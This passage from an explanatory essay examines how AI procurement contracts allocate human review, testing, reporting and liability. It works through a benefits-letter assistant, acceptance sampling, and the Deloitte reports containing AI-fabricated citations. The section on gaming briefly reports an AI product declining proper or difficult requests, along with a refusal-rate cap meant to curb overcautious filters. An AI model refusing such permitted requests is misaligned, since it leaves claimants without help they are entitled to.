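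Another optional line, which appears in both sets, requires the supplier to notify the customer immediately if the product is producing incorrect outputs. Read literally, this is nearly unworkable. If 2% of the benefits assistant's drafts are faulty, it produces about 13 incorrect outputs a day, and a supplier that knew of them would have to notify the customer of each one.

The logging clauses may be more useful to a customer than either kind of report. Both sets require the supplier to keep automatic logs that can record the system's outputs, and to give the customer access to them throughout the contract. The benefits agency could draw its random sample of 400 drafts from these logs without relying on the supplier's choice of test cases.

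#### Changes to the product: clause 32.5

Clause 32.5 covers both kinds of product. The supplier must notify the customer at least 90 days before a modification takes effect, describing the change and any effects it may have on performance. The modification must then meet the same acceptance testing requirements as the original product. The agency could use the notice period to have people grade drafts from the new version before any claimant receives one.

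The drafting has some gaps. The clause on acceptance testing is optional, so a customer that left it out would have no requirements to repeat. Clause 32.5 lists retraining the model among the modifications that need notice, but the template excludes "Retraining", a capitalised term it doesn't define, from its definition of a modification. A supplier could therefore argue that it can retrain the model without notice.

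The 90 days' notice also applies to correcting errors. A separate clause requires the supplier to repair faults within a number of business days that the parties fill in, and the Australian Government's standard marketplace terms set this at five. A supplier that found and fixed the cause of the wrong deadlines would struggle to comply with both clauses unless the customer waived the notice.

### Model clauses from the EU and the US

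The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turn many of the AI Act's duties into promises to a customer. They are a working document and don't represent the Commission's official position, but a public body that signs a contract with them now can bind its supplier to Article 14's design duties well before the Act imposes them.

These clauses require testing mainly before delivery. The supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the customer's own environment if the customer asks, and hand over the documentation by delivery. Setting the thresholds beforehand is a strength because neither side can adjust the standard to fit the result. Both human grading and an automated benchmark would fit this wording.

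After delivery, the supplier must keep its risk management up to date and correct any breach of the clauses. The system must also meet the accuracy levels set in an annex until the contract ends. A customer whose own reviewers found too many faults months after delivery could therefore rely on the annex, if it defines accuracy in terms reviewers can measure. The clauses require the supplier to equip the people assigned to oversee the system, but don't specify which party employs them.

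#### The US government's drafts

The US General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which federal agencies buy commercial products. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would have required suppliers to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight". They would also have had to show summaries of the system's intermediate steps, the reasons a request went to a particular model, and the sources the system used, with links and relevant excerpts.

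The excerpts would help a reviewer most, while the summaries call for more caution because they can hide errors. But all of this concerns the product's design, and the draft left the government to decide whether anyone would look at the excerpts or summaries.

The draft gave the government the right to test the deployed product at any time, but only through "automated assessments" with its own benchmarks. The supplier had to provide the tools for these tests and regularly evaluate outputs against verified factual sources, but this evaluation excluded outputs produced under the government's contract. Under such a clause, the benefits agency could have run a benchmark and the supplier could have checked other outputs, and both could have complied without reading any of the letters to claimants.

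Suppliers' reporting duties were also limited. On request, they had to provide existing documents, including performance metrics and known limitations. They had to report within seven days any change they identified that made outputs materially less truthful or caused certain other problems. For a new model, they had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try it alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. That period would allow a side-by-side human review, but the draft didn't require one.

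After objections from industry, GSA issued a heavily revised draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft exempts trade secrets from the duty to provide documents, caps what suppliers pay towards decommissioning a system, and gives suppliers a chance to fix problems before the government terminates a contract for cause.

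The March draft covered contracts for AI capabilities in general, while the June draft covers those in which a large language model will process government data. The June draft exempts models embedded in common commercial products and uses that are incidental to the contract. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its requirements must flow down the whole supply chain. These requirements would reach model developers who may have no contract with the government.

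The June version is also a draft. GSA published it to collect comments before deciding on any further action, such as a formal rule, so it doesn't yet oblige suppliers to do anything.

#### A toolkit for business customers

*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by The Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers model clauses for companies that buy AI services. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade body, published it in July 2026. Although the clauses are written from the customer's side, they make the customer responsible for reviewing outputs before relying on them. In legal, medical and other settings where errors could cause material harm, the customer "shall implement robust human review and independent verification".

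The supplier has to measure the product's performance instead. It promises a minimum accuracy and a maximum hallucination rate for agreed tasks, and reports on both within 15 days of the end of each month. The customer also gets reasonable access to the underlying measurements. Of the four model contracts, this one has the strongest duty to report.

However, the schedule that should explain how the supplier measures accuracy is still a placeholder. It lists labelling methods among the subjects to address but doesn't specify any, so the supplier could use people, an AI judge or a fixed answer key. The measurements also come from a validation set (a prepared collection of test cases) rather than from letters the product has written for real claimants.

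As defined, the hallucination rate could also miss outputs whose only fault is an omission, because it counts outputs with inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Where the duties fall

None of the testing clauses in these four model contracts names human-in-the-loop review or human feedback as a required test, alone or alongside red teaming. The Australian template relies on "best industry practice", the EU clauses on metrics the parties define, GSA's March draft on automated assessments, and the business toolkit on its unwritten schedule. A customer that wants people to grade outputs must therefore add that duty to the contract.

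| Law or model | Status | Who must make the product overseeable | Who must supply reviewers | Is human test review required? | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | Enacted; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Supplier | Customer | No, but the supplier must monitor performance | Customer passes relevant information to the supplier |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Applies now | No one | Publisher, if it wants the exemption from disclosure | No | None on test results |
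| UK GDPR, Article 22C | In force | No one | Customer, when the affected person asks | No | None on test results |
| Digital Transformation Agency template | Template | Supplier | Supplier's oversight staff must be competent, but their number and tasks are open | No | Optional, every three months, for configured and bespoke products |
| European Commission clauses | Working document | Supplier | Open | No, but the supplier must test before delivery | Test documents by delivery, with later updates |
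| GSA clause, March version | Draft, since revised | Supplier | Open | No, but the government may run automated tests | Existing documents on request |
| Bridge and colleagues toolkit | Template | Open to negotiation | Customer | Method not yet written | Monthly, from the supplier |

### Limits on reading and reusing outputs

A contract may restrict a supplier that wants to test its product by human review. The March version of the GSA clause required "eyes off" procedures, under which the supplier's staff could read government data only if this was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The supplier also had to log and justify any human access. Reading 400 letters a month to estimate a fault rate is useful but hard to call strictly necessary. The agency placing an order could relax this rule, and would have been wise to if it wanted its supplier to grade outputs.

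The rule protects the privacy of people whose addresses, incomes and illnesses appear in the letters. But a customer can't demand that the supplier's staff check the letters and also never see them. If personal details were removed first, staff could still check the tone, but not always the deadline.

Contracts also restrict what a supplier can do with corrections. In the Australian template, the customer's datasets include its outputs and any annotated versions. The supplier mustn't incorporate the outputs into an AI system unless doing so is part of the agreed service. Under the EU clauses, the supplier may use the customer's datasets, including labelled versions, only to perform the contract, unless an annex provides otherwise.

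GSA's March draft similarly barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve models, and allowed them to use feedback containing such data only for the contract in question. If clerks at the benefits agency corrected 60 deadlines, the supplier could use the corrections to fix the agency's own assistant, but not to retrain a model that other customers share.

The toolkit by Bridge and colleagues suggests a way to tell the supplier what needs fixing without sharing the letters. It distinguishes the customer's data, which the supplier can't use for general improvement, from feedback, which covers suggestions and comments about the service. For example, "The assistant counts from the date of receipt but should count from the date of the decision" would be feedback, and it reveals nothing about any claimant. An analyst who has grouped the corrections by cause can write such a sentence,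 and it may be more useful to the supplier than the 60 edited letters.

### Supplier or customer?

Suppliers have good reasons to want customers to review outputs. The customer decides what an output is for and often holds the records needed to check it. A supplier with hundreds of customers can't know each one's rules. Bridge and colleagues think it is reasonable to start from the principle that suppliers can't actively monitor every customer's use, but they object to using that principle to move all the risk to the customer.

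Some suppliers also depend on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members should answer only for what they control. It says most contractors integrate or use a model that someone else developed, and they can't make the developer disclose intermediate steps or stop its staff from reviewing content. The association wants the clause to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate, and to hold them to commercially reasonable efforts on duties that need the developer's help.

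The argument is strong for duties that concern the inside of the model, since a small software firm has little leverage over a large AI company. It is much weaker for the duty to read outputs. If the agency gives the firm that sells the benefits assistant access to both the letter and the decision notice, the firm can check the letter's deadline against the notice without the model developer's permission.

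Customers can answer that only the supplier can change the product. The supplier also knows when it has released a new version and can see whether a fault at one agency affects others. If 30 agencies each read 400 drafts a month, they spend 600 hours in total, and several may find the same fault separately. The supplier could find a shared fault with far less reading. But a sample pooled across agencies reflects their average, so it could miss an outdated guidance page at one agency.

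If customers bear the whole cost of finding and correcting faults, the supplier gains less from preventing them. Ben Green similarly objects that oversight policies let vendors avoid blame for the harm their tools cause. A clause that makes the customer "responsible for review" can have this effect even if the customer has too few staff to review the output.

Approval review is better done by the customer than by the supplier, because a clerk can open the claimant's file and the agency is accountable for the letter it sends. The supplier still has to make this review practical by showing the clerk the sources behind each draft. But a supplier that also runs the service, for example by answering claimants on the agency's behalf, should provide the reviewers itself.

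Test review is harder to assign because each party has an interest in the result. A supplier wants a low fault rate, and a customer that can claim a refund may want a high one. Bridge and colleagues would settle disputes using the supplier's measurement data and the agreed method. This is convenient, but a customer that doubts the supplier's figures has to challenge them with the supplier's own records.

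It seems better for the customer or an independent reviewer to choose the sample and grade it. The supplier should provide the logs, repair the faults and check whether other customers have them. A small customer that lacks the staff to review outputs could share an independent reviewer with others that use the same product, as long as the reviewer samples each customer's outputs separately.

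## Writing a review obligation that can be checked

Suppose the benefits agency signs a contract with the clause "The supplier shall ensure appropriate human review." Three months later, claimants start missing appeals because of wrong deadlines, and the agency wants to prove that the supplier breached the clause.

The agency's claim would probably fail. The supplier could reply that one of its engineers reads twenty drafts a quarter, and nothing in the contract sets a higher number. The faulty letters are weak evidence, because careful reviewers miss faults too. The supplier has no duty to record its reviews, so the agency may have no other evidence. The supplier could even argue that the agency's own clerks counted as the human review.

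Vague wording is still useful because the parties sign before they know which faults the product will have, and a court can apply "appropriate" to a problem nobody foresaw. So the agency should keep the sentence and add terms that either side can check against a record.

### The clause, term by term

| Term | Wording for the benefits assistant | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs covered | Every draft the assistant writes in a calendar month, before staff edit it, including refusals to answer | Compare the number of drafts in the log with the number of questions received |
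| Sample | The agency draws 600 drafts at random after the month ends | Repeat the draw from the same list and random seed |
| Reviewers | An outside firm supplies people with a year's experience of benefit decisions who have caught at least 80 of 100 seeded faults. Its fee doesn't depend on the results | Work histories, test scores and the firm's contract |
| Material shown | The question, the draft, the decision notice, the payment record and the current regulations, but not the clerk's verdict | The review software's record of the files it displayed |
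| Time per case | At least five minutes on average, and at most 50 drafts per reviewer a day | Opening and closing times |
| Rubric | The yes-or-no questions in a schedule. Changes need both parties' consent and never apply to a month already sampled | Dated versions of the schedule |
| Serious faults | Any error or omission that could make a claimant miss a deadline, lose money or give up a right. A second reviewer must confirm it from the file. All other faults are minor | Both verdicts, and the document that settles the point |
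| Acceptance rule | The month fails if more than 10 of the 600 drafts have a serious fault | Count them |
| Records | Both parties receive all 600 verdicts within 15 working days, with reasons, times and the product's version number | Look for late or missing entries |
| Audit | Either party may have 100 verdicts regraded each quarter. The agency may inspect the supplier's logs and record of changes | Compare the two sets of verdicts |
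| Repair | The supplier stops a serious fault from recurring within two working days, if necessary by switching off that kind of letter, and removes the cause within 20 | Grade new drafts of the same kind |
| Price | The month's fee falls by 10% for a second failed month in a row and by 25% for each one after that. After four in a row, the agency may leave | Invoices |
| Model change | Before a new model, set of instructions or search system goes live, reviewers grade 600 drafts it has written for recent questions, under the same rule. Urgent repairs may go live first if review follows within five working days | Version numbers in the log |

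A random seed is a number that determines a computer's random choices, so anyone with the same list and seed gets the same 600 drafts. The parties can take the seed from a public lottery held after the month ends, so neither can choose a favourable one.

Opening and closing times can't show whether a reviewer was paying attention, so reviewers also have to pass a test with seeded faults. The parties will sometimes disagree about whether a fault is serious. If they still disagree after the second reviewer's verdict, an expert they chose in advance should decide, and the decision should be final for that month's count.

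Grading 600 drafts at five minutes each takes 50 hours a month, or about a third of one full-time job.

### The limit of ten serious faults

If a share $p$ of all drafts has a serious fault, the chance that the month passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{600}{k}p^k(1-p)^{600-k}$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that the sample contains exactly $k$ seriously faulty drafts.

| True rate of serious faults | Seriously faulty drafts among 20,000 | Expected in the sample | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
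|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 3 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 200 | 6 | 96% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 300 | 9 | 71% | 29% |
| 2% | 400 | 12 | 35% | 65% |
| 3% | 600 | 18 | 3% | 97% |

If the parties regard a serious fault rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, this rule exposes them to similar risks. The supplier has a 4% risk of failing with an acceptable product, and the agency has a 3% risk of passing an unacceptable one. But the rule doesn't guarantee any particular fault rate. A product with a 2% rate produces 400 seriously faulty drafts a month and still passes about one month in three.

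An agency that can't accept 2% could lower the limit to 8. A 2% product would then pass only 15% of the time, but a 1% product would fail 15% of the time, so the agency would mostly shift its risk to the supplier. The agency needs a larger sample to reduce its own risk without adding to the supplier's. With 1,200 drafts and a limit of 18, a 1% product still fails about 4% of the time, while a 2% product passes only 13% of the time. Grading that many drafts takes 100 hours a month.

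A product that stays at 1% has a 4% chance of failing each month by bad luck, and about a 40% chance of failing at least once in a year. The worked clause therefore cuts the price only after two failed months in a row, which reduces the chance of an undeserved cut to about 2% a year. A product at 2% would still have an 87% chance of failing two months in a row within six months. The supplier has to start repairing each serious fault as soon as reviewers confirm it, whether or not the month fails.

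All these figures assume the reviewers are right. If they miss 30% of serious faults, a product with a 2% serious-fault rate passes 78% of the time instead of 35%. If they wrongly mark 1% of sound drafts as seriously faulty, a product with a 1% rate fails about 65% of the time instead of 4%. Having a second reviewer confirm each serious fault protects the supplier and takes little work, because there will usually be only a dozen or so to check.

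#### Where the method comes from

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this kind of rule, called acceptance sampling, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Telephone equipment came in large batches, and inspecting every part was expensive. They calculated how many parts to inspect and how many defects to allow in order to keep the risk of accepting a bad batch, called the "consumer's risk", at a chosen level. The risk of rejecting a good batch became known as the "producer's risk". The US military used sampling plans to buy supplies during the Second World War, and the international standard ISO 2859 includes plans derived from them.

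A factory could send back a rejected batch or inspect it part by part, but the agency can't recall letters that claimants have already acted on. After a failed month, the agency should instead search for other letters with the same faults and write again to the people affected.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming later told managers to stop depending on inspection for quality, because sorting finished goods doesn't improve the process that makes them. His criticism would apply to a clause that required only the price cut, but the worked clause also requires the supplier to remove the cause of each serious fault.

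### How the parties could game it

A supplier that grades its own product has a reason to be lenient. Suppose 3% of drafts have a serious fault, so the sample of 600 contains 18, but the supplier's staff record only nine and the product passes that month. The worked clause avoids this by using outside reviewers. If the supplier insists on doing the grading, an outsider should regrade 100 of the 591 drafts its staff passed, chosen at random. This has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the nine unrecorded faults. One could be an honest mistake, but finding others month after month would be hard to explain that way.

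If the supplier knew in advance which drafts reviewers would read, it could also use a better, more expensive model for those, and the sample would be better than the rest of its work. Volkswagen similarly admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Drawing the sample after the month ends prevents the supplier from treating the reviewed drafts differently.

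The supplier could also make the assistant refuse difficult questions, so that only easy ones produce letters. Bridge and colleagues suggest in their toolkit a cap on the refusal rate, the share of proper requests that the product declines or fails to process. The cap is meant to stop overcautious filters from making a product useless, but it would also discourage this trick. In the worked clause, reviewers grade refusals along with other outputs, so an unjustified refusal that could cost a claimant money counts as a serious fault.

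Narrow definitions are harder to spot because they look precise. If the contract lists ten kinds of serious fault, the supplier has little reason to prevent an eleventh. The worked clause therefore defines serious faults by what could happen to the claimant and includes omissions. A list is still useful for giving examples, and the parties can add to it when reviewers find a new kind of fault.

If every known fault costs the supplier money, its staff have a reason not to look for faults or report them. Only faults in the random sample should affect the price. The supplier should be able to report other faults without penalty if it repairs them on time, but should pay much more for hiding a known fault. US aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

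The agency also has an incentive to overcount, since an eleventh serious fault could save it a quarter of the month's fee. The outside reviewers and the right to regrading protect the supplier from inflated counts. A sliding scale, such as a deduction of 2% of the fee for each fault above ten, would also make less money depend on one arguable draft.

### Suppliers' objections

For a cheap product, 50 hours of expert grading a month could cost more than the product itself. The parties can split the cost, grade 600 drafts every quarter instead of every month, or reduce the sample after a run of good results, as ISO 2859 allows for manufacturers. Bridge and colleagues mention joint audits, in which several customers share an assessor, as a common compromise on security audits. This could work here too if the assessor still sampled each customer's drafts separately.

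Suppliers also worry about confidentiality. According to Bridge and colleagues, they strongly resist on-site audits because of competition, disruption and possible liability to third parties. Common compromises are an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or a SOC 2 report, which is an outside accountant's assessment of a company's controls, mainly over security. A SOC 2 report can show that the letters are stored safely, but not that their deadlines are right. The worked clause needs few visits anyway, because the reviewers grade drafts without seeing the model's code or training data.

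A third complaint is that customers cause some of the faults. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends assigning each risk to the party that controls it. The supplier would be responsible for meeting the specification, using approved tools and testing properly. The customer would be responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, its later changes, and any use outside the agreed purpose.

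For the benefits assistant, this means recording a cause for every serious fault. Suppose reviewers confirm 14 serious faults, and the supplier shows that five came from an outdated guidance page the agency provided. Only the other nine count towards the acceptance rule, so the month passes. All 14 should stay in the fault rate the agency reports, because the claimants got wrong letters whoever was to blame. The supplier should have to prove the cause, since it holds the record of which pages the assistant consulted.

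The supplier usually worries most about unlimited liability. One wrong deadline could cost a claimant months of income, and 300 such errors could cost more than the contract is worth. Morgan Lewis suggests requiring the supplier to correct or redo defective work first, applying the contract's general liability cap to ordinary defects, and setting separate or higher caps for risks such as breaches of confidentiality or data protection. The worked clause also caps its price cuts at a quarter of a month's fee.

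Under Bridge and colleagues' template, suppliers face a larger penalty for downtime than for inaccuracy. If the service is available less than 99% of the time, the customer gets back half of the month's fees. If the product misses its accuracy target, fees aren't reduced, though the customer may leave with a refund of prepaid fees after two periods in a row below the target. A supplier would lose more from an afternoon's outage than from a month of wrong answers, unless the customer left or sued. Bridge and colleagues insist that fee credits shouldn't be the customer's only remedy, although suppliers typically want them to be.

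An Australian agency could attach the sample, the rubric and the limit to clauses already in the Digital Transformation Agency's template. The template has clauses on service credits and "cure plans" for performance problems, and an optional one on auditing the supplier's AI records.

### Permission to read people's data

Reviewers can't grade a letter about someone's benefits without learning about that person's life. Apple faced this problem in 2019, when *The Guardian* reported that contractors grading recordings from Siri, its voice assistant, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

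The grading was a reasonable test. Contractors judged whether Siri had responded properly and whether the user had meant to activate it. Apple said the contractors heard less than 1% of daily activations. But many users didn't know anyone was listening, and the accidental activations, which most needed a human check, were recordings users never meant to make.

Apple suspended the grading, apologised, and later restarted it only for users who had opted in, with its own employees listening. Users had meanwhile sued in California over accidental recordings and their disclosure to others. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to a $95 million settlement, made public in January 2025, that offered up to $20 per device. In October 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into Siri recordings. The settlement shows how expensive it can be to address permission only after people have listened to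 recordings, though it didn't establish that human grading is illegal.

Asking users to opt in respects them, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the fault rate among volunteers may not hold for all users. Depending on the country's data protection law, a public agency may be able to rely on its legal duties instead of consent and so keep a random sample. The agency should still tell claimants, in the letter itself, that a reviewer may read it.

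The contract should let reviewers use the letters only for grading, and only on a system that logs access and blocks downloads. It should also set a date for deleting copies. The software can hide names and addresses but must leave dates and amounts visible.

### Who takes the blame

A badly written review clause can also turn the reviewer into a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if they had little control, which protects the system and its makers. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

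One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

A benefits clerk could be in the same position if she has 90 seconds per letter and can't open the decision notice. She would have little chance of catching a wrong deadline, but her name would be on the approval.

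Contracts can do the same thing to a whole organisation. Morgan Lewis recommends excluding the supplier's liability for claims that result from the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review. This is fair if the agency never reviewed the letters. But the supplier could argue that any fault that reached a claimant proves the review failed, and the exclusion would then cover nearly every claim. The contract should limit the exclusion to cases where the agency skipped the review or ignored its agreed conditions, so that the supplier isn't released when a reviewer follows the procedure but misses a fault.

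Reviewers sometimes deserve blame, though. Elish's crumple zone argument depends on how much control the person had, so it doesn't excuse a clerk who has enough time and the right files but approves 300 letters an hour without reading them.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A good test of the clause is a case in which the people nearest the AI had plenty of control. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. CFO Dive reports that the contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, contained citations to works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a court case.

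#### Who checked, and who found the errors

Deloitte's staff had used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. The client had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, but not for these tasks. In a September 2025 letter released by the Department of Finance, a Deloitte partner said staff had been trained to check outputs against sources. They had also reviewed the AI's output, which "corrected some errors" but not all.

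Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised in a letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Under a clause that required only "appropriate human review", a lawyer could have quoted the partner to argue that the firm had complied, or the chief executive to argue that it had not.

The client had also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", nine of which were about broken links. But the invented books and articles that later caused the scandal had no links, so testing links couldn't have exposed them.

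An academic found the errors by recognising that the sources were wrong. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge with identifying the errors as AI hallucinations. On 22 August, a journalist sent the department some examples, including two books that their supposed author had confirmed didn't exist. The finance department, which the contract required Deloitte to notify of certain serious events, also learned of the problem from the media, according to the Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

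Deloitte assured its client the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out the invented quotation, which the report attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The report had also cited one invented book six times, each time with its own page numbers. Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same book chapter and gave no page numbers, so a reader couldn't tell whether the chapter supported all six statements.

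The department then checked the references line by line. At least 17 of the report's 141 footnotes cited a work the checker couldn't find. Even this check was inconsistent. One government report appeared four times with the wrong number, and the checker queried it twice and marked it "Accurate" twice.

#### What the contract provided

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations based its claim on a general standard. In a letter it has released, the department told Deloitte that the final payment depended on a report that met "professional quality standards", and asked for that payment back. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price. This was the amount of the last instalment and did not reflect how faulty the report was or what the errors had cost.

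The contract also required notice of a "Significant Event". Deloitte told the finance department that it didn't think the errors had the kind of material adverse impact the contract described. Like "appropriate", "Significant Event" left the parties room to disagree about whether it applied.

#### What a specified review would have changed

The acceptance rule for the benefits assistant doesn't suit a single report, where even one invented judgment is unacceptable. A better clause would have listed the tasks for which Deloitte could use AI. It would also have required someone outside the project team to confirm, before the client accepted the report, that each source existed, that each quotation appeared where cited, and that the source supported the statement. If the reviewer had found even one invention, the client would have withheld acceptance and payment until Deloitte corrected the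 report and the reviewer checked it again.

Looking up 141 footnotes at five minutes each takes about 12 hours. A random sample of 20 would have included at least one of the 17 untraceable works more than nine times out of ten. The department would then probably have sent the report back instead of publishing it and seeking a refund. Checking whether the sources support the report's statements takes longer and requires someone who knows welfare law.

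An independent reviewer would also have mattered. Deloitte later commissioned a review that it called independent, but the firm's own chief risk officer directed it. The firm concluded that the corrections didn't affect its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes a critic who argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation. Experts would have to examine the analysis itself to settle that dispute, because checking citations isn't enough.

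The problem continued after the refund. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies, attributed to real researchers, in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. In October 2026, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a quick refund on an A$166,000 study of merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this time the firm had disclosed in the report that it used AI to gather and summarise research, but the disclosure didn't lead anyone to check the references before publication. Critics outside the government found the invented references, starting with a post on Reddit, and Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) also credits "internet sleuths". The government first told Deloitte to correct and reissue the report. By late November it had suspended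 the firm from state government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

Stanciuc also reports that *Guardian Australia* found wrong sums in the appendix. It gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they added up to A$659 million. It isn't clear whether AI caused that mistake, but a reviewer told to check the totals would have caught it.
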